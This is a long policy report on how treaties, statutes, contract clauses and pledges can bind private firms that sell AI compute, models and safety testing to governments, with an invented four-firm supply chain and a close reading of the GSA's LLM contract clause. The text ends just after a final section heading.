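# Binding standards for private contractors that supply AI compute, models or safety services to governments

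## What governments buy from AI suppliers, and what makes a standard binding

Governments buy much of the artificial intelligence they use from private firms. A supplier is a firm that provides computing power, AI models or safety testing to a government, either directly or through another firm. Standards for suppliers cover, for example, how they protect government data, what they disclose about their models and whom they let inspect their work. A standard binds a supplier when another party can compel it to comply or impose consequences if it doesn't. That party may be a regulator, a court, the agency that buys or another firm in the supply chain, depending on how the standard came to apply to the supplier.

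### Three kinds of supply

Compute means the chips, data centres and cloud services on which developers train and run AI models. Governments often buy it as a cloud service. The US Missile Defense Agency ordered two and a half years of cloud hosting from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for $397.6 million, according to OrangeSlices AI's *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026). The order is for general cloud services, which can run an AI model or a payroll system. It falls under a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have been the only suppliers on that contract since December 2022, ExecutiveBiz reports. Suppliers also plan to provide hardware specifically for AI. *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026) reports that AWS and the chip designer Nvidia plan to put 100,000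 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computation, into "AI factories" for federal use.

In the best-known purchase of models, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Each was worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025), so the four could cost up to $800 million in total. In May 2026 the Pentagon, by then renamed the Department of War, added agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle, and gives no contract values. Anthropic is absent, after a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models.

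Safety services are testing, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), monitoring, auditing and similar work that a government or supplier buys to judge or reduce the risks of an AI system. The sums are much smaller than for compute or models. In July 2025 the UK government hired Rethink Priorities UK for £5 million to do research and evaluations for its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The official award notice, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), puts the initial estimate at half that. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, planned a tender of €9.08 million in six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

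A buyer's bargaining power differs across the three markets. The UK evaluation contract drew 18 tenders, 13 of them from small and medium-sized firms, while the missile agency's cloud order drew one bid. A single order proves little about the whole cloud market, but only four firms held places on the contract under which it was issued. A ministry can probably get strict terms more easily from an evaluator than from a cloud host. It is also likely to deal with the same firm in more than one role. All four holders of the Pentagon's cloud contract are among the eight companies of May 2026, and Google also won one of the model awards of 2025. A duty written for "cloud companies" or "AI labs" would therefore fit some suppliers badly, so it is safer to attach the duty to the work a firm does under the contract.

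### The size of the market

Estimates of the whole market depend heavily on the counting method. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, searched US federal contract descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and found 1,743 new contracts between September 2023 and March 2026. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts, which could grow to $91.8 billion. The Pentagon accounted for 98.9 percent of that potential value. Large firms held most of the money, but 87 percent of the firms had only one or two contracts. A rule with high fixed costs would therefore affect many small suppliers as well as a few large ones.

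A keyword search misses cloud orders whose descriptions don't mention AI, and it counts a contract in full even when AI is a small part of the work. These errors can change the total substantially. The same team found $675 million in commitments for January 2022 to September 2023, while GovWin IQ's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025), a market-research count covering a period less than twice as long, found $5.6 billion.

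AI is a small part of public purchasing on either count. US agencies committed about $793 billion to contracts of every kind in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO's *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025* (2026). The $7.2 billion is less than half a percent of that per year. It is smaller still beside the $2.52 trillion that the world will spend on AI in 2026, according to a projection Denford and colleagues cite. This limits what a government can demand as a customer. A large supplier that dislikes a clause can often afford to turn the order down, though a firm built around defence work cannot.

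### One order, four firms

Several firms usually supply one AI service. One may develop the model, another host it and a third build it into the finished application (Legal 500, *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause*, 2026). In July 2026, for example, the defence contractor Leidos and the cloud company CoreWeave partnered to offer secure AI cloud services for US defence and intelligence work (Edwards, *Leidos, CoreWeave Team Up on Secure AI for National Security*, 2026).

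The prime contractor is the firm that signs the contract with the government and answers for its subcontractors. The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for much of the US government. Its early draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), also defines the "contractor" as whoever contracts directly with a government agency.

The example order is an invented contract that helps show which firms a rule applies to. In it, a ministry pays an integrator, the prime contractor, $40 million a year for an AI service. The integrator hires three other firms.

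| Firm | What it supplies | Share of the yearly $40 million | Signs its contract with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator | The finished service | $22 million, after paying the others | The ministry |
| Model developer | The AI model | $10 million | The integrator |
| Cloud host | The compute that runs the model | $6 million | The integrator |
| Evaluator | Safety testing | $2 million | The integrator |

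The ministry has a contract with only one of the four firms. If the developer changes the model in a way that weakens its safeguards, the ministry complains to the integrator, which may have had no say in the change. The evaluator takes its fee from the firm whose service it tests.

In other arrangements, the firms would hold different positions in the supply chain. Under an October 2026 agreement between Anthropic and the GSA, public bodies can get the Claude models directly from Anthropic, from resellers and increasingly through the large cloud platforms, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026). The model is the same in each case, but the developer is the prime contractor only when it sells directly, and otherwise there is normally at least one other company between it and the government.

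Evaluators also work through partners and subcontractors. The nonprofit FAR.AI leads the group that won the EU tender's lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) lists SecureBio and SaferAI as partners and GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. But SecureBio (2026) counts GovAI and Nemesys Insights as members of the consortium. The difference matters if something goes wrong, because partners in a joint bid normally answer to the buyer together, while a subcontractor answers to the firm that hired it.

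### The vocabulary of a government contract

A purchase usually begins with a solicitation, the document in which an agency says what it wants, invites offers and sets out the terms the winner must accept. The Pentagon issued the solicitation for its next big cloud contract, worth up to $21.6 billion over ten years, on September 8, 2026, with offers due on October 6 (MeriTalk, *DISA Opens Bidding on $21.6B UCM Core Cloud Contract*). An agency has the most bargaining power at this stage, because after the award it can generally add a new duty only if the supplier agrees or an existing term allows it.

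Flow-down requires the prime contractor to put the government's terms into its contracts with subcontractors. Which subcontractors are covered depends on what triggers the duty, and the GSA changed that trigger between the draft and final versions of its clause for large language models. The June draft tied the duty to four roles in the supply chain. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* dates the final clause to October 19, 2026. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the final text requires flow-down only to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying, operating or monitoring the AI.

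In the example order, that trigger almost certainly covers the cloud host, since the ministry's data sits on its machines. It covers the developer if the developer runs the model itself and receives the ministry's prompts. If the developer only supplies a copy of the model for the host to run, it may never handle government data, and the terms may not apply to it. An evaluator that tests with made-up prompts could be exempt for the same reason.

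The order of precedence determines which document prevails when a government clause and a supplier's commercial terms conflict. The GSA clause overrides the contractor's commercial agreements, and Mondaq expects industry to keep resisting this rule. Suppose the developer's standard terms forbid a use that the ministry's contract with an integrator allows. The ministry's contract prevails against the integrator, but it does not change the integrator's separate contract with the developer unless flow-down has added the ministry's terms to that contract. Without flow-down, the integrator has promised the ministry something it has no right to deliver.

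A government can end a contract early in two ways. Termination for convenience lets it end the contract without any breach if it pays defined costs. Termination for cause, or default, applies when the supplier has broken the contract, and often follows a warning and a chance to put things right. The GSA's June draft required written notice and time to fix the breach, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Debarment is a formal decision that bars a firm from new government contracts for a period. In the example order, the ministry can terminate only the integrator's contract, but the other three firms would then lose their income from the order even if they had done nothing wrong.

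### Four routes to a binding duty

A treaty binds the states that join it. A private supplier normally has no duties under the treaty until a state turns it into domestic law. Under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997, for example, governments agreed to make bribery of foreign officials a crime, and national prosecutors bring cases against firms under national statutes. If a state fails to legislate, other states can press it through whatever procedure the treaty provides, but their complaint is against the state, and the firm carries on as before. The advantage of a treaty is that it can put the same duty on suppliers in many countries at once.

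A statute or regulation binds the firm directly. A regulator, prosecutor or court can enforce it against any firm within its scope, including one that has never signed a government contract. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a developer in the example order could owe duties even though its only contract is with the integrator. A legislature can also write a statute that covers only government suppliers. In the United States, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand have proposed requiring firms with Pentagon AI deals of $100 million or more to report thefts of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and similar security incidents within 72 hours. The firms would also have to certify at least every 90 days that the information they have given is still accurate (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The proposal was still a bill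 in October 2026, and if it passed, the defense secretary would then have 180 days to write the regulations.

A contract clause binds the firm that signs it. The buying agency enforces it against the prime contractor, which enforces the matching terms against its subcontractors. Members of the public harmed by the service can seldom sue under the contract. The remedies can be quick, however. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reports that the GSA clause lets the government suspend use of a model at any time. The GSA published its first draft in March 2026 and had the clause in force by October. That speed left the clause on a weak legal footing, because the GSA issued it as a deviation from its own acquisition regulation. Until formal rulemaking is complete, the clause is agency policy that the GSA can rescind. A supplier that has already signed remains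 bound by its contract, but the next solicitation might omit the clause.

The last route starts with a voluntary pledge, such as the White House Accord that AI companies signed in September 2026. Nobody can enforce the pledge itself, though a regulator may be able to act against a firm that misleads customers about keeping it. A pledge becomes binding when a buyer makes it a condition of a contract or a regulator writes it into a rule, which the buyer or regulator can then enforce. Voluntary guidance can become binding in the same way. The US standards agency NIST wrote its AI Risk Management Framework for voluntary use, and the GSA clause now uses the framework's list of tasks to decide which subcontractors flow-down can reach. That made only the list binding, and the framework's advice on how to manage risk is still optional. When a government is said to have "adopted" a voluntary standard,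 the contract's text shows which parts it copied.

### The questions a standard must answer

Whichever route a drafter takes, the text has to settle five matters, and the example order shows how each can go wrong.

- Who is covered? A threshold of $100 million per government contract would catch the integrator if its order ran for three years, at $120 million in total. It would miss the developer, which has no contract with the ministry and earns $30 million over the same period.
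- What must they do? The GSA clause requires 30 days' notice before a contractor adds or replaces a model. The integrator can give that notice only if the developer tells it in time, so the developer needs a duty of its own.
- Who checks? The evaluator is the obvious candidate, but it depends on the integrator for its $2 million and may see only what the integrator and the developer choose to show it.
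- What follows a breach? Termination punishes the integrator and also deprives the ministry of a service its staff may rely on every day. A ministry with no replacement ready will hesitate to use it.
- Who answers for harm? An official may use the service for something the contract forbids, on a model whose safeguards failed, after a test that missed the fault. The ministry and at least three of the firms then each have someone else to blame.

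## Setting the standard by treaty

A treaty works through states, so several things must happen in each state before the treaty affects an AI supplier. Three international texts come closest to covering firms that sell AI to governments: a Council of Europe convention on AI, a non-binding 2008 document on private military and security companies (firms that sell services such as armed guarding or operating weapons), and a United Nations draft on the same kind of company.

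### From signature to supplier

Suppose a treaty requires suppliers to retest an AI model after any significant change, and the ministry in the example order belongs to a country that wants to join. By signing, the government signals that it intends to join, but it is bound only once it ratifies, usually after a vote in parliament. Most treaties also need a minimum number of ratifications before they bind anyone. Many treaties stall between signature and ratification. For example, North Macedonia signed the Council of Europe convention in May 2026 but still had an analysis and a review of its national law to complete, according to Meta.mk's *Macedonia Signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

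The country must then turn the treaty into domestic law, which it may do narrowly, late or not at all. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Working Group on the use of mercenaries* summarises a study of laws on private military and security companies in 60 countries. The study found gaps in regulation serious enough for the working group to call for a binding international instrument. Loose treaty wording makes the problem worse. Meta.mk reports that North Macedonia's justice minister praised the AI convention because states can fit its measures to their own legal systems. That makes joining easier, but a supplier could then face different duties in two countries that have both ratified.

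Next, the law has to make the duty a condition of something the supplier needs, normally a licence or a government contract. If the country uses contracts, the retesting duty falls on the integrator, because only the integrator signs with the ministry. The developer that changes the model is not bound unless the law also requires the integrator to include the duty in its subcontracts. Finally, a national authority has to check compliance and impose consequences for breaches. It may lack staff or access to the model, or it may answer to the same government that relies on the service every day.

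The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 already sets binding standards for weapons transfers. Mosidze (2025), in *Weapons, Private Military and Security Companies, and International Law*, explains that each party must keep a list of controlled arms and appoint an authority with the power to refuse, suspend or revoke transfer licences. The Central African Republic is a party, but personnel of the Russian Wagner Group still used arms that exporters had sent to its state forces. This breached the end-user certificates, which are promises about who will use the goods. A ministry could similarly pass on its access to an AI model, even if every licence was in order. A treaty on AI suppliers would therefore need checks on use after delivery as well as approval before it.

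### The Council of Europe's AI convention

In May 2024 the Council of Europe adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU.

Article 3 requires each party to apply the Convention to AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law when public authorities carry them out, or when private actors do so "on their behalf". The Convention's explanatory report gives work under a contract with a public authority as an example. The integrator in the example order almost certainly qualifies, and the cloud host probably does while it runs the ministry's system. The developer's status is less clear, because if it only licenses a general-purpose model to the integrator, it is arguably selling a product and not acting for the ministry.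 The Convention has no rule on how far down a supply chain "on their behalf" extends.

For all other private actors, a state must address the risks but may choose the method. It can apply the Convention's own principles and obligations to them, or it can take "other appropriate measures". It announces the choice in a declaration when it signs or ratifies, and can amend the declaration at any time. Only three of the signatories had filed one by late October 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, and each chose differently:

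- Norway will apply the Convention's principles and obligations to private actors directly.
- The EU will apply them through its AI Act, to firms that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there.
- Ukraine will take other appropriate measures, which its declaration doesn't specify.

A developer selling the same model in all three places could therefore have three sets of duties under one treaty. The EU's wording may also not cover some compute suppliers, since a firm that rents out chips doesn't obviously place an AI system on the market or use one.

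The Convention's exclusions matter more for government suppliers than any of this. A party need not apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, provided those activities respect applicable international law and its own democratic institutions. The Convention does not cover national defence at all. In Denford and colleagues' count of US federal AI contracts, the Pentagon accounted for almost all the potential value, so even US ratification could leave most of that market untouched. Article 3 also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exclusion would cover much of an evaluator's work before a model's release.

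Where the Convention does apply, its obligations fall on states. Article 16, for example, requires each party to adopt measures for identifying, assessing and reducing risks, including, where appropriate, testing before first use and after a significant modification. That is close to the retesting duty above, but each state decides what counts as significant, who does the test and who sees the result. A supplier can't comply with the Convention until a legislature or ministry has decided these points.

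Supervision also begins at the national level. Article 26 requires each party to have one or more oversight bodies that act independently and have the powers, expertise and resources they need. Article 24 requires each party to report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it has applied the Convention to public authorities and private actors. States are to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they agree on. Suppliers face no international inspections, and no international court can fine them.

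None of these articles binds anyone yet. The Convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories and one ratification. The EU had ratified on 15 May, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Because the EU isn't a member of the Council of Europe, at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from members. If all four came in December 2026, the Convention would take effect on 1 April 2027, and the first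 national reports might not arrive until 2029.

The United States, home to most of the suppliers in the Pentagon's model and cloud contracts, signed the treaty in September 2024 but had not ratified it by that October count. Ratification usually requires the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

### The Montreux Document

States have more experience with armed contractors than with AI suppliers. After the use of armed contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan raised questions about who was responsible for their conduct, Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross led talks that produced the Montreux Document in September 2008. Seventeen states agreed on the text, and around 60 now support it. Its most useful idea for AI is to divide duties among three kinds of state, according to their relationship with the company.

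| State | Relationship to the company | What the document recommends | Equivalent in an AI order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracting state | Hires it | Check its record, put rules of conduct into the contract, monitor performance | The ministry's country |
| Territorial state | Has it operating on its soil | Require authorisation, set conditions, monitor compliance | Unclear: perhaps where the data centre stands, or where the people affected live |
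| Home state | Has its registration or, if that is elsewhere, its principal place of management | Authorise services abroad, monitor compliance, impose penalties | The developer's or host's country |

One state may fill two or three of these roles. When different states fill them, each has a different means of control. For example, the contracting state can withhold payment, while the home state has access to the company's managers and records.

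The Montreux Document creates no new law, as its preface states. The first part restates duties that states already have, chiefly under the Geneva Conventions and human rights treaties. For example, a state that hires a company keeps its own obligations. A government that ignores one of these duties may break international law, but that would be true without the document too. The second part lists more than 70 good practices, such as those in the table, which governments can ignore without breaking any rule.

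The document's practical effect therefore depends on governments copying it into statutes, licences and contracts. Mosidze judges that it has had limited impact on the control of weapons and lacks effective enforcement. It has been more useful as a shared vocabulary. The EU and Switzerland treat it as a baseline in the UN negotiations, although Iran rejects references to it because states didn't negotiate it at the UN.

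The role of territorial state is the hardest to transfer to AI. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on PMSCs* (2025) points out that surveillance and data services are difficult to trace because the company may have no physical presence where its client operates. Unlike an armed guard, who works in one country at a time, a model may run in one country, serve a ministry in a second and help decide what happens to people in a third. The authorities in the third country may not know that the supplier is involved.

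### The United Nations draft instrument

The UN has tried for at least fifteen years to go further than Montreux. Its expert group on mercenaries prepared the Human Rights Council's *Draft of a possible Convention on Private Military and Security Companies* (2011), which never became a treaty. In 2017 the Council set up the present intergovernmental working group and left open whether the group's text should be binding. The group published a fifth draft in October 2025 and a revision on 27 March 2026, which delegates discussed at their seventh session that spring. The Council extended the group's mandate to October 2026, according to Global Survivors Fund's *Towards an international legal framework* (2025), so any further session depends on a renewal.

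Article 5 of the draft covers registration, licensing and recruitment, and lists standards for companies, including human rights due diligence (finding and reducing the harm their work may cause) before and throughout their operations. Privacy International (2026), a campaign group that proposed amendments to the revised draft, quotes the wording, which refers to promoting due diligence and promoting training in human rights and humanitarian law. "Promote" is a weak verb, and a company could plausibly meet such a standard with a policy document and a slide deck. For training, Privacy International would replace "promote" with "conduct", which would give an inspector something to check.

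Article 11 of the fifth draft is firmer and would require states to regulate how companies acquire, store, move and dispose of weapons, through licences, customs checks and other controls. It borrows from the Arms Trade Treaty but goes further and may include cyber weapons. Mosidze finds two gaps that drafters of AI rules should recognise. The first is that companies have no duty to keep records of their weapons activities, which leaves an authority with little to inspect afterwards. The second is that some provisions cover a company's "personnel and subcontractors" while others omit personnel for no apparent reason. A similar omission in rules for an AI supply chain could exempt the developer, the host or the evaluator.

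Remedies depend on a court having jurisdiction, and delegates disagreed about jurisdiction at the sixth session in April 2025. The UN Human Rights Council's *Progress report on the 6th session of the Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group* (2025) records a US objection that Article 10 of the draft then under discussion seemed to give a country jurisdiction over the foreign staff and foreign subcontractors of companies based there, as well as the companies. The United States also argued that a suspect's mere presence in a country shouldn't be enough for jurisdiction, except for the few crimes that any state may prosecute. The United States and Italy wanted to delete the relevant paragraph. The Red Cross and TRIAL International, a group that seeks justice for victims of international crimes, opposed the deletion because it would leave victims of a multinational company with fewer courts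 to turn to.

Delegates were just as divided over whether the text should be binding. Pakistan, Cuba, Egypt, Ecuador, Iran and the African states as a group wanted a binding instrument. Cuba argued that a voluntary text would give a false impression of progress and delay a binding one. Britain, the United States, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and Turkey preferred a non-binding text, at least at first. Britain warned that a treaty could get few ratifications and have little effect, while the American delegate argued that non-binding declarations often lead to treaties later. EU members reserved their position. South Africa, which chairs the talks and favours a binding text, said it would join any consensus that filled the gap.

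The Montreux Document gives some support to both sides. As Britain argues, it probably attracted many more states than a binding text would have. But it is now eighteen years old and, as Cuba points out, no treaty has followed.

### Is an AI supplier a military or security company?

If these texts already cover AI suppliers, a drafter could build on them and skip years of negotiation. The Montreux Document defines private military and security companies by what they do, "irrespective of how they describe themselves". Its non-exhaustive list of examples includes armed guarding, maintaining and operating weapons systems, detaining prisoners, and advising or training local forces. The revised UN draft's list, also non-exhaustive, adds "intelligence and investigation" and a broad final category, "other logistical and operational support to armed and security forces", which includes support in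 cyberspace.

Suppose the ministry in the example order is a defence ministry that uses the service to analyse intelligence.

| Firm | Montreux Document | Revised UN draft |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator, if it runs the service | Doubtful: intelligence is not among the examples | Yes, as intelligence |
| Model developer | Unlikely | Possible, as operational support |
| Cloud host | Unlikely | Possible, as logistical or operational support |
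| Evaluator | Possible, if its test reports count as advice to forces | Possible, for the same reason |

The argument for including such firms is strongest for surveillance. Privacy International contends that a company providing surveillance for military or security purposes is already a private military and security company. It argues that surveillance was a minor part of the industry's services when the working group began in 2017 and has since become central. One of its examples is Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that offered its services to Ukraine's defence ministry early in the war. Privacy International proposes adding "including by means of digital surveillance technologies" after "intelligence and investigation", so that no such firm could dispute its status. It also proposes adding data protection to the required impact assessments and creating a new article on buying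 and using surveillance technology, modelled on the article on weapons.

In 2022, DCAF, a Geneva centre that studies the governance of security forces, worked with Privacy International to produce *Understanding Private Surveillance*. It examines how the Montreux Document and other existing standards could help states regulate some surveillance providers and technologies.

Extending the category to AI suppliers in general looks like a mistake. Under the phrase "logistical and operational support", a cloud company could count as a military company because it hosts an army's payroll, and the table shows that an evaluator might qualify by writing a report. The same cloud company would fall outside the category if it instead hosted a welfare agency's fraud detector, which could do more harm to more people. The duties also suit AI suppliers badly. Training in the individual use of force is useless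 to a data centre operator, and the draft's provisions on licensing and weapons weren't designed for a supplier that replaces its model every few months.

Adding a third group of firms would also give delegates more to disagree about, since Saudi Arabia, India and China already want a clearer distinction between military and security companies. The *EU Statement* from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, similarly asks the UN's mercenary experts not to conflate mercenaries with private military and security companies, because a narrower scope would make their work more effective.

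Switzerland fairly replies that a narrow definition creates loopholes. A firm that operates a surveillance network for border police shouldn't escape the rules by calling itself a software company. The definition can cover that case if it depends on what a firm does under a particular contract. It would then apply to a supplier's work running surveillance, detention or weapons systems for armed or security forces. Suppliers that only sell those forces computing power or a general model would fall outside it and need separate rules.

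### The Manchester Compact and other proposals

The most prominent new proposal for international AI rules is the "Manchester Compact", which British Prime Minister Andy Burnham put forward on 30 November 2026. The G20 group of major economies would agree the compact at its summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards: humans should stay in control of AI systems and be able to intervene, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should assess how companies manage those risks, and AI should benefit the public. Britain's AI Security Institute is expected to propose technical standards as a basis for the talks.

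So far the Compact is a set of principles from one government. The safeguards concern AI developers in general and contain no special duty for firms that sell to governments, though a ministry could already copy the ones on incident reports and outside assessment into its contracts. An agreement among G20 leaders is normally a political commitment, which would fit Britain's preference for a non-binding text on military companies. Even a political commitment may be hard to get. Hornung's *Burnham* reports that when Burnham was asked in early November whether Britain could bring the United States and China to agree on supervising AI, he said that it "feels challenging". HeadTopics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* reports that he has also acknowledged that the world can't wait for the summit to act.

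In a 2026 letter to Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD, Darren Jones, a former British Cabinet Office minister, called for a new multinational treaty to regulate the development of AI. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* quotes the letter. The Council of Europe is considering a regional legal framework on private military and security companies. Its Committee of Ministers agrees that this could complement the UN's work, according to a reply published by the Council of Europe. Such a framework could cover the surveillance firms discussed above, but probably not an ordinary cloud host.

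### Drafting a treaty for AI suppliers

Anyone drafting a new treaty has to decide whether it should apply to listed services or to risky uses. A firm can tell in advance from a list of services, such as compute, models and safety testing, whether it is covered. But the list would also cover a firm that only hosts a government's payroll system, and it would soon go out of date. The UN's experts on mercenaries feared that the draft treaty on military companies might be out of date before states adopted it. The Framework Convention is based on risk instead, which copes better with new technology but leaves firms and ministries to argue over each case. A treaty could combine the two approaches by listing services in an annex that the parties update by vote, and applying its heavier duties only where the government uses the service to make decisions about people's liberty, safety or income. The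 payroll host would then have to report security incidents but wouldn't need a full impact assessment.

Defence contracts are harder to cover, because a treaty may lose the states that buy the most if it includes them, but would miss those states' largest contracts if it doesn't. The Arms Trade Treaty is a possible model for a compromise, since its parties accept duties on military goods while their own authorities do the licensing. An AI treaty could exclude military operations and classified details but keep duties on the supplier's conduct, such as retesting a changed model, keeping records and reporting thefts of model weights to a national authority with security clearance. The weakness of this approach is that other states would have to take that authority's word for much of what it found, but it would still be better than excluding defence completely.

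The treaty must also say which state deals with a multinational supplier. Suppose the ministry and the integrator are in country A, the developer has its headquarters in B and the data centre stands in C. If the treaty gives the whole job to the home state, then B has to police a contract it has never seen. If it gives the job to the buyer, A has to inspect a building in C. Following Montreux, the treaty could assign each duty to the state that can carry it out:

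- Country A writes the terms into the contract, requires flow-down and can stop payment.
- Country B licenses the developer, inspects its records and can penalise its managers.
- Country C gives inspectors access to the data centre.

Each country would also need a duty to share evidence with the others, and one of them should coordinate. Country A is the best candidate because it holds the contract and knows what the service is for. The treaty should define the developer's home as the place where it is actually managed. Otherwise, the developer could choose its regulator by registering a subsidiary in a convenient country. The law of state responsibility would still determine when a state is itself liable for a supplier's conduct.

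The last choice is between a binding treaty with few parties and a non-binding text with many. The number of parties matters less here than in most treaties, because a government that buys AI can impose terms by contract even if the supplier's home state never joins. Ten countries that each placed an order like the example would together spend $400 million a year. If they bound themselves to use identical clauses, a supplier would have to accept or refuse one set of terms and couldn't use one ministry's concessions to win the same from another. The largest AI companies could still refuse, since even $400 million is a small sum to them. The group would also have no power to inspect a developer in a country outside the treaty.

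A G20 text could include the home states of the largest developers, but judging by the G20's record, it would not bind them. It is probably better to start with the small binding agreement among buyers, limited to clauses they can enforce themselves and open to others. The G20 text could then use the same definitions, so that a home state that later legislates doesn't create a second standard.

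## Setting the standard by national procurement rules

Countries that agreed to buy AI on identical terms would need a clause to start from. The United States already has one in the GSA's clause 552.239-7001, which covers large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots and AI agents. Most of the clause's terms concern government data.

The GSA released a first draft of its AI procurement terms in March 2026, a second on 17 June and the final text on 28 September. It acted under M-25-22, a memorandum in which the White House budget office told agencies to put certain terms into their AI contracts, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). Suppliers objected that the March draft was too broad, and the GSA made further changes in response to more than 75 comments on the June draft. Most of the changes narrowed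 what suppliers must do.

### Which contracts the clause covers

The clause applies only if the agency is buying a system in which an LLM is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the LLM or comes out of it. This covers a chatbot that answers questions about welfare benefits, but not a contractor's use of an LLM to draft its own invoices or a payroll system with a minor chat feature. In the last two cases, the clause is automatically removed from the contract unless the contracting officer (the official who signs for the agency) specifies otherwise.

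The March draft covered any contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" without defining the term. The June draft covered any contract in which an LLM would process government data, which could have included a firm that ran one agency document through a translation tool. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that a trade association, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, warned that such broad wording would discourage contractors from using AI at all.

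The final scope may be wider in one respect. The June draft exempted LLMs embedded in common commercial products such as word processors, but the final clause expressly includes document and productivity tools when the LLM is a material feature. It therefore probably covers an office suite that an agency buys for its AI assistant. If the agency buys the suite only for its spreadsheets, the supplier has a good argument that the assistant is incidental.

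Government data covers the government's inputs to the model and the model's outputs, but Mondaq notes that the final definition of outputs excludes metadata and logs. Those records could expose an investigation by showing, for example, a sudden rise in an agency's queries about one foreign port, even if nobody outside the agency read the prompts. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, had proposed protecting records that exist because of government use and reveal, alone or in combination, how the government works. The final clause defines "government usage context" by nearly the same criteria, according to *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026).

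### Which subcontractors receive the terms

The hardest argument over the drafts was about who should be responsible for a model that one firm makes and another runs. The June draft had a separate flow-down clause for each of its four roles: developer, operator, integrator and service provider.

Nvidia objected on behalf of firms that publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The publisher may never receive government data or even know that a contractor is using its model, so it can't comply with the terms. PSC (2026), a contractors' council, also called it unworkable to pass the terms down to these developers. Palantir, which sells a platform on which customers run other firms' models, said it was "irrational" to hold platform providers responsible for models they don't control.

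The final clause largely meets Nvidia's objection, since its requirements now flow down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Palantir got less of what it wanted, because the prime contractor is still responsible for complying with the whole clause. The contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, and can show this with their signed attestations and existing audit or certification documents. The June draft would have required an attestation from a firm in each of the four roles, according to Mondaq's *GSA Seeks Comment On Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026).

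The final text still mentions the four roles but no longer defines them, and it omits the companion clauses written for them. According to Mondaq, it is unclear whether the GSA will issue new clauses. Until it does, each prime contractor has to draft its own subcontract wording, and two integrators could word the same duty differently for the same cloud host.

### Which document prevails

Software firms normally sell on their own standard terms, which they can change when they like. The GSA limits this in all its commercial purchases, according to a memorandum from its procurement chief, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026). A supplier can change its terms on its own only if the change isn't material. Both sides must sign any change that raises the price, lowers the level of service or alters the government's rights. A supplier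 that thinks an agency has broken the terms must keep performing while it pursues the dispute. This rule matters to AI developers, who usually respond to a customer's misuse by closing the account.

The AI clause takes precedence over commercial agreements, including terms that a user accepts by clicking a box. Suppliers had expected to rely heavily on their commercial terms and opposed this rule in both rounds of comments. They won only a clarification that the clause supplements the standard commercial contract terms and doesn't displace other laws or mandatory clauses. The GSA had already dropped the March draft's licence to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose".

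### Limits on government data

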